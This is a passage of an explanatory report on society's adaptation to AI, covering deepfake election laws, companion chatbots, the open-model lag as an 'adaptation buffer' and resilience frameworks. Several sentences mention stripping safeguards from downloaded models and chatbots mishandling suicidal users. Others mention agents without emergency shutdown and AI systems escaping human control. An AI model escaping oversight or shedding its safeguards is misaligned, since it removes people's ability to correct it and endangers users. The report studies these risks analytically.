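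Texas and California passed laws against deceptive election deepfakes in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and by 2025 more than half of the states had some rule on them, so the problem was not simply that lawmakers were too slow. Many of the rules cover only deceptive portrayals of candidates. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two newer Californian laws, one because it restricted free speech and the other because federal law protects online platforms. Slower technological change would not have resolved the conflict between disclosure rules and free speech. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write a new rule for AI because it said its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already applied.

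It is unknown whether the ads changed votes. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment, in which a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is a sizeable effect by the standards of political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot, while most people see a campaign video in passing. Persuading voters also does not necessarily harm them. The harm that Maham and Küspert had in mind would be closer to false beliefs about candidates, or a public that no longer trusts genuine recordings, and the spending figures do not measure either.

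### Private life

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so chatbots do not appear to have replaced friends for most of them.

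The link between chatbot use and loneliness could run in either direction. Chatbots may draw people away from others, or people who are already lonely may be more likely to try one. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also lead to both. A survey that questions people only once cannot tell these possibilities apart, because it does not show which came first.

Experiments can provide better evidence, but they also have limits. In a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation. Participants who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But they chose how much to use it, so this result has the same weakness as Gallup's, and the trial had no group without a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues (2025),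 in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking with a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely over a week. Both results could be true if a conversation comforts someone today but makes them less inclined to call a friend next month. A week is too short to test this.

For mental health more broadly, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Chatbots designed for mental health support are available at any hour and can bring small to moderate improvements in depression. But in simulated conversations about suicide, both specialised and general models respond inconsistently. Researchers outside the companies have little access to real conversations, so it is hard to know how often chatbots respond badly to actual users.

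The first American laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York on 5 November 2025 and in California on 1 January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in some circumstances, to remind users that they are not talking to a person. The companion app Replika had been available since 2017, and more than two years before the laws took effect, Maham and Küspert had cited the suicide of a man after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. A crisis procedure is cheap, and companies could have had one from the start. Nobody can say whether it would have saved that man, but other services already had such procedures, and lawmakers required them for chatbots only after millions of people were using chatbots.

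### Where lag and harm coincide

Schools come closest to what Maham and Küspert described. Students adopted the technology first, the two largest districts were still working out their rules years later, and at least one good experiment shows that a common way of using it can reduce learning. The lag is equally clear in private life, but the evidence of harm there consists of grave individual cases and correlations that researchers cannot yet interpret.

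The worsening position of young people in occupations exposed to AI, and the lack of new support for them, are much better documented than anything in schools, public debate or private life. Whether AI is responsible is still disputed. In public debate, AI has clearly spread rapidly, but no harm to voters has been measured, and lawmakers have not simply failed to legislate in time.

No study in any of the four areas compares a place where AI spread quickly with a similar place where it spread slowly, which is necessary to test the effects of speed. Researchers could partly do this by comparing students under New York's pause with students in districts that allow AI, but this would cover only classroom use, not use at home.

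## How societies can adapt, and what is known to work

A government that thinks society is falling behind AI can try to slow the technology down or help people adjust faster. Maham and Küspert's brief offered little beyond education and redistribution for helping people adjust. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller account a year later. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or who can get them.

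Measures such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who can download it are called "capability-modifying interventions". Bernardi and colleagues expect them to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can also remove the safeguards from models they download, and a filter meant to stop terrorists from learning virology may also block medical students. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway, with about 27% of climate finance going to preparation.

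### From a new capability to harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their example is spear phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails tailored to particular victims. A company develops a model that writes convincing messages, criminals get access to it, and they use it to write to an arms manufacturer's staff. The initial harm occurs when an employee lets the criminals into the manufacturer's systems. The impact comes later, perhaps when a hostile state buys the stolen designs.

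Adaptation can interrupt this chain at three points:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, for example by hiding staff contact details or punishing offenders.
- **Defence** makes the use less likely to succeed, for example through staff training and warnings about suspicious emails.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after an initial success. The manufacturer could keep some false documents on its servers to mislead thieves.

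Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but it can be extended to job losses. Suppose a company sells accounting firms software that can do the work of trainee bookkeepers, and the firms stop hiring trainees. The initial harm is that young people miss out on a first job, and the impact is that they earn less for years or never enter the profession. Avoidance could mean subsidising trainee posts or taxing automation for a while, as Lehr and Restrepo suggest. For defence, colleges could teach students to check the software's work, so that firms still have a reason to hire them. Remedies would include income support and retraining. Of these measures, Bernardi and colleagues discuss only financial compensation, noting that a generous enough payment could leave displaced workers better off financially.

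The framework fits job losses less well than phishing. Preventing a phishing attack sacrifices nothing of value, but the software that replaces a trainee also makes accounting cheaper. Avoidance therefore gives up some of that benefit, while defence and remedy can keep it. Money also cannot fully make up for losing a first job, because the trainee loses experience as well as pay.

To choose among such measures, society has to assess the risks, identify possible responses, implement them and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a continuing cycle, and call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to carry it out. The risk assessment can draw on tests run before a model is released, data on how people use it and reports of incidents.

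Economists still disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. Governments can improve income support before this is settled, because it helps people who lose their jobs for any reason. But a subsidy for trainees in AI-exposed occupations could be badly targeted if remote work caused the fall instead.

Society has adapted to dangerous technologies before. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's shorter account of the framework, describes how road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped, and so did seat belts, airbags and crumple zones. The last three are changes to the car itself, so the example supports safer products as much as adaptation. The adaptation was also slow, because people had been driving for more than half a century before deaths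 began to fall.

### Buying time

Maham and Küspert worry about how fast people adopt AI. Bernardi and colleagues instead define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI at a given level of diffusion, meaning how available it is. Under their definition, the amount of use can change, so a tax that discourages firms from automating would count as adaptation, while a developer delaying a model's release would be capability-modifying.

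In a staged release, a developer first gives a small group access to a model and then makes it more widely available. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this because it gives society more time to adapt and because early use can reveal problems while few people are exposed to them.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, develops a similar idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A dangerous capability first appears only in the most advanced models, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly. Toner calls the time before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use this time to stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA or help power companies improve their security.

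According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. She opposes trying to block access indefinitely, because the controls would have to become more invasive as the necessary computing power became cheaper.

Researchers usually estimate the buffer by measuring how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The lag is how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with three in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can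 complete. The lag varies by model. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The lag seems somewhat longer for cyberattacks, one of Toner's main concerns. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

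Some of these estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. On either measure, the lag is less than a year, which may be enough time to fix urgent software flaws but is far less than the EU needed to agree on its AI Act.

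For many of Maham and Küspert's concerns, there may be no buffer. A criminal may have to wait for a model without effective safeguards, but students can use a new capability as soon as a company adds it to a popular chatbot, and schools have to deal with it straight away. To give schools time, the company would have to withhold the product from paying customers, which it has little commercial reason to do.

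### Resilience measures and their funding

Bengio and colleagues use "resilience" more broadly than Bernardi and colleagues, for the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. They apply these four functions to the labour market:

| Function | What it does | Labour-market examples |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Makes a shock less likely or less severe | Monitoring skills to identify occupations at risk; wider access to digital infrastructure |
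| Absorb | Keeps essential functions going during a shock | Unemployment insurance; training run jointly by government and business |
| Recover | Restores normal functioning afterwards | Reskilling and redevelopment programmes |
| Adapt | Reduces vulnerability to future shocks | Lifelong learning |

The measures also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Retraining could fail similarly if people learn new skills but nobody is hiring beginners.

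Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether resilience measures work against harms from AI. Their examples come from other threats, and many measures for AI are new or lack systematic evaluation. The Turkish school experiment is one of the few direct tests of a way to reduce such harm, and it changed the AI product as much as the school. Unemployment insurance clearly gives people money while they look for work, but it is much less certain whether retraining can keep up with AI, because the new skills may also become automatable.

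Funding for adaptation is small compared with investment in AI. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI had committed $50 million to causes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity, and Anthropic $10 million to research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact. The UK's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants, and Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint fund of $2 million. Together these come to less than $70 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on resilience is only one of the causes it will fund. Pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data centre project alone total $500 billion over four years.

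AI investment is still growing. In July, the Singapore Consensus, an international agreement on research priorities, reported that this year's total was on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Resilience funding would have to grow just as quickly to remain the same small share of AI investment. That share leaves out ordinary public spending on unemployment benefits, schools and cybersecurity, some of which makes society more resilient to AI.

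### Measuring whether a society is prepared

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes the kind of measure that the 2023 brief lacked. It assesses a country's preparedness in three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources for responding immediately after a shock, such as emergency plans and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more cybersecurity specialists.

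Gandhi and colleagues applied this approach to Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. Australia ranked in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. It also did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. The researchers identified possible improvements in medical stockpiles, screening and training for chemical and biological threats, government cybersecurity and the cyber workforce.

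The assessment did not give Australia an overall score. Without a standard for adequate resilience or comparable results from other countries, the researchers could not judge whether the country was prepared enough. The assessment also describes a single point in time. To find out whether adaptation is keeping pace, researchers would have to repeat it and compare the results with changes in AI.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with tools. Their 16 indicators include how much autonomy the agents have, whether the company can stop them quickly and whether it reports incidents publicly. For a first trial, they searched 21 public Microsoft documents and analysed 142 relevant passages.

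Microsoft's documents were strongest on controlling agents' identities and permissions, testing capabilities and providing security tools. They contained no commitment to an emergency shutdown, although some products can block risky actions as they happen. Incident reporting was limited, and "remediation" generally meant fixing security problems rather than compensating people harmed by agents. Microsoft also did not rule out deploying models in its critical risk category, though these would undergo further review and mitigation.

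Simons and colleagues noticed that coverage was best where resilience matched Microsoft's product strategy and weakest where commitments might conflict with its commercial interests. This is plausible, but evidence from one company cannot establish a general pattern. Microsoft may also have protections it does not disclose, and the documents cannot show whether it carries out the ones it describes.

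Neither version measures most of Maham and Küspert's concerns. The Australian trial covered none of their four areas directly, though Gandhi and colleagues suggest extending the framework to emotional dependence and the loss of cognitive skills. The company version covers whether Microsoft describes agents as "digital colleagues", which could affect how much people trust them, but it does not measure the effects on jobs.

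The broader frameworks do better. Bernardi and colleagues cover public debate through their election example, and Bengio and colleagues cover both public debate and work. Both papers treat education mainly as a way to prepare people for AI, and say little about how schools should adapt. For private life, the Singapore Consensus recommends testing chatbots' effects on mental health in real-world trials and releasing them gradually, as in clinical trials. This would apply staged release to one of the harms that Maham and Küspert described.

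### The case for resilience as policy

Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy proposals on resilience, although they expect AI to transform society slowly. They argue that nobody can identify all the risks of a general-purpose technology before people use it. They also argue that, because experts disagree so deeply about AI, policymakers should favour measures that help regardless of which experts turn out to be right.

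Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments protect the free press and fair labour markets, hire more technical experts, fund research on AI risks, set up early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. They also support open models and competition between several regulators, but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

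Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that restricting access to powerful models would gain "a few months" at most. If a government relied on this alone, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could leave society exposed. The estimate roughly matches the measured lag of open models. It is also a reason to use those months well, which is close to Toner's position.

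Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience. Building resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they doubt that the US federal government is good at this. Governments can more easily issue an order to a few AI companies. This is a problem for their proposal, because it depends on the same institutions whose slowness raised the concern that society can't adapt fast enough.

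### Objections to relying on resilience

Relying on resilience may shift responsibility from developers to the public. Simons and colleagues note that talk of resilience can make technological change seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but someone has to pay for retraining workers and securing hospitals. If taxpayers pay, companies have less reason to avoid causing harm.

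Societies can build resilience while still holding AI developers responsible for safety. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation alongside safeguards on models, and Bengio and colleagues discuss liability and insurance as ways to make developers bear more of the cost. Simons and colleagues' indicators could also show where companies leave safety to their customers. These proposals answer the objection only if governments adopt such rules.

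AI built for defence can also help attackers, because a tool that finds software flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that powerful tools for finding flaws have been freely available for years and have become a standard part of cyber defence. Defenders have better access to their own systems and can fix flaws before criminals find them.

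According to the Singapore Consensus, new AI capabilities have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding flaws helps only if someone repairs them in time, which is more likely at large software companies than at schools or small hospitals, which may take a long time to install a fix. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Stockpiles and disease monitoring are safer investments there because they do not require more capable AI.

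The most serious difficulty is that some harm may become irreversible before society adapts. Bernardi and colleagues warn that severe labour market disruption could cause political instability that is harder to fix than the early job losses. Toner does not expect her strategy to be enough if several dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She is also less optimistic about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

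Adaptation works best when people can learn from early mistakes. Schools can revise a bad policy on chatbots, and governments can raise unemployment benefits that prove too low, although some students and workers will already have lost out. A society cannot learn in this way from an engineered pandemic that kills millions. The case for restricting or delaying a capability is much stronger for such harms, even if the delay lasts only a few months.
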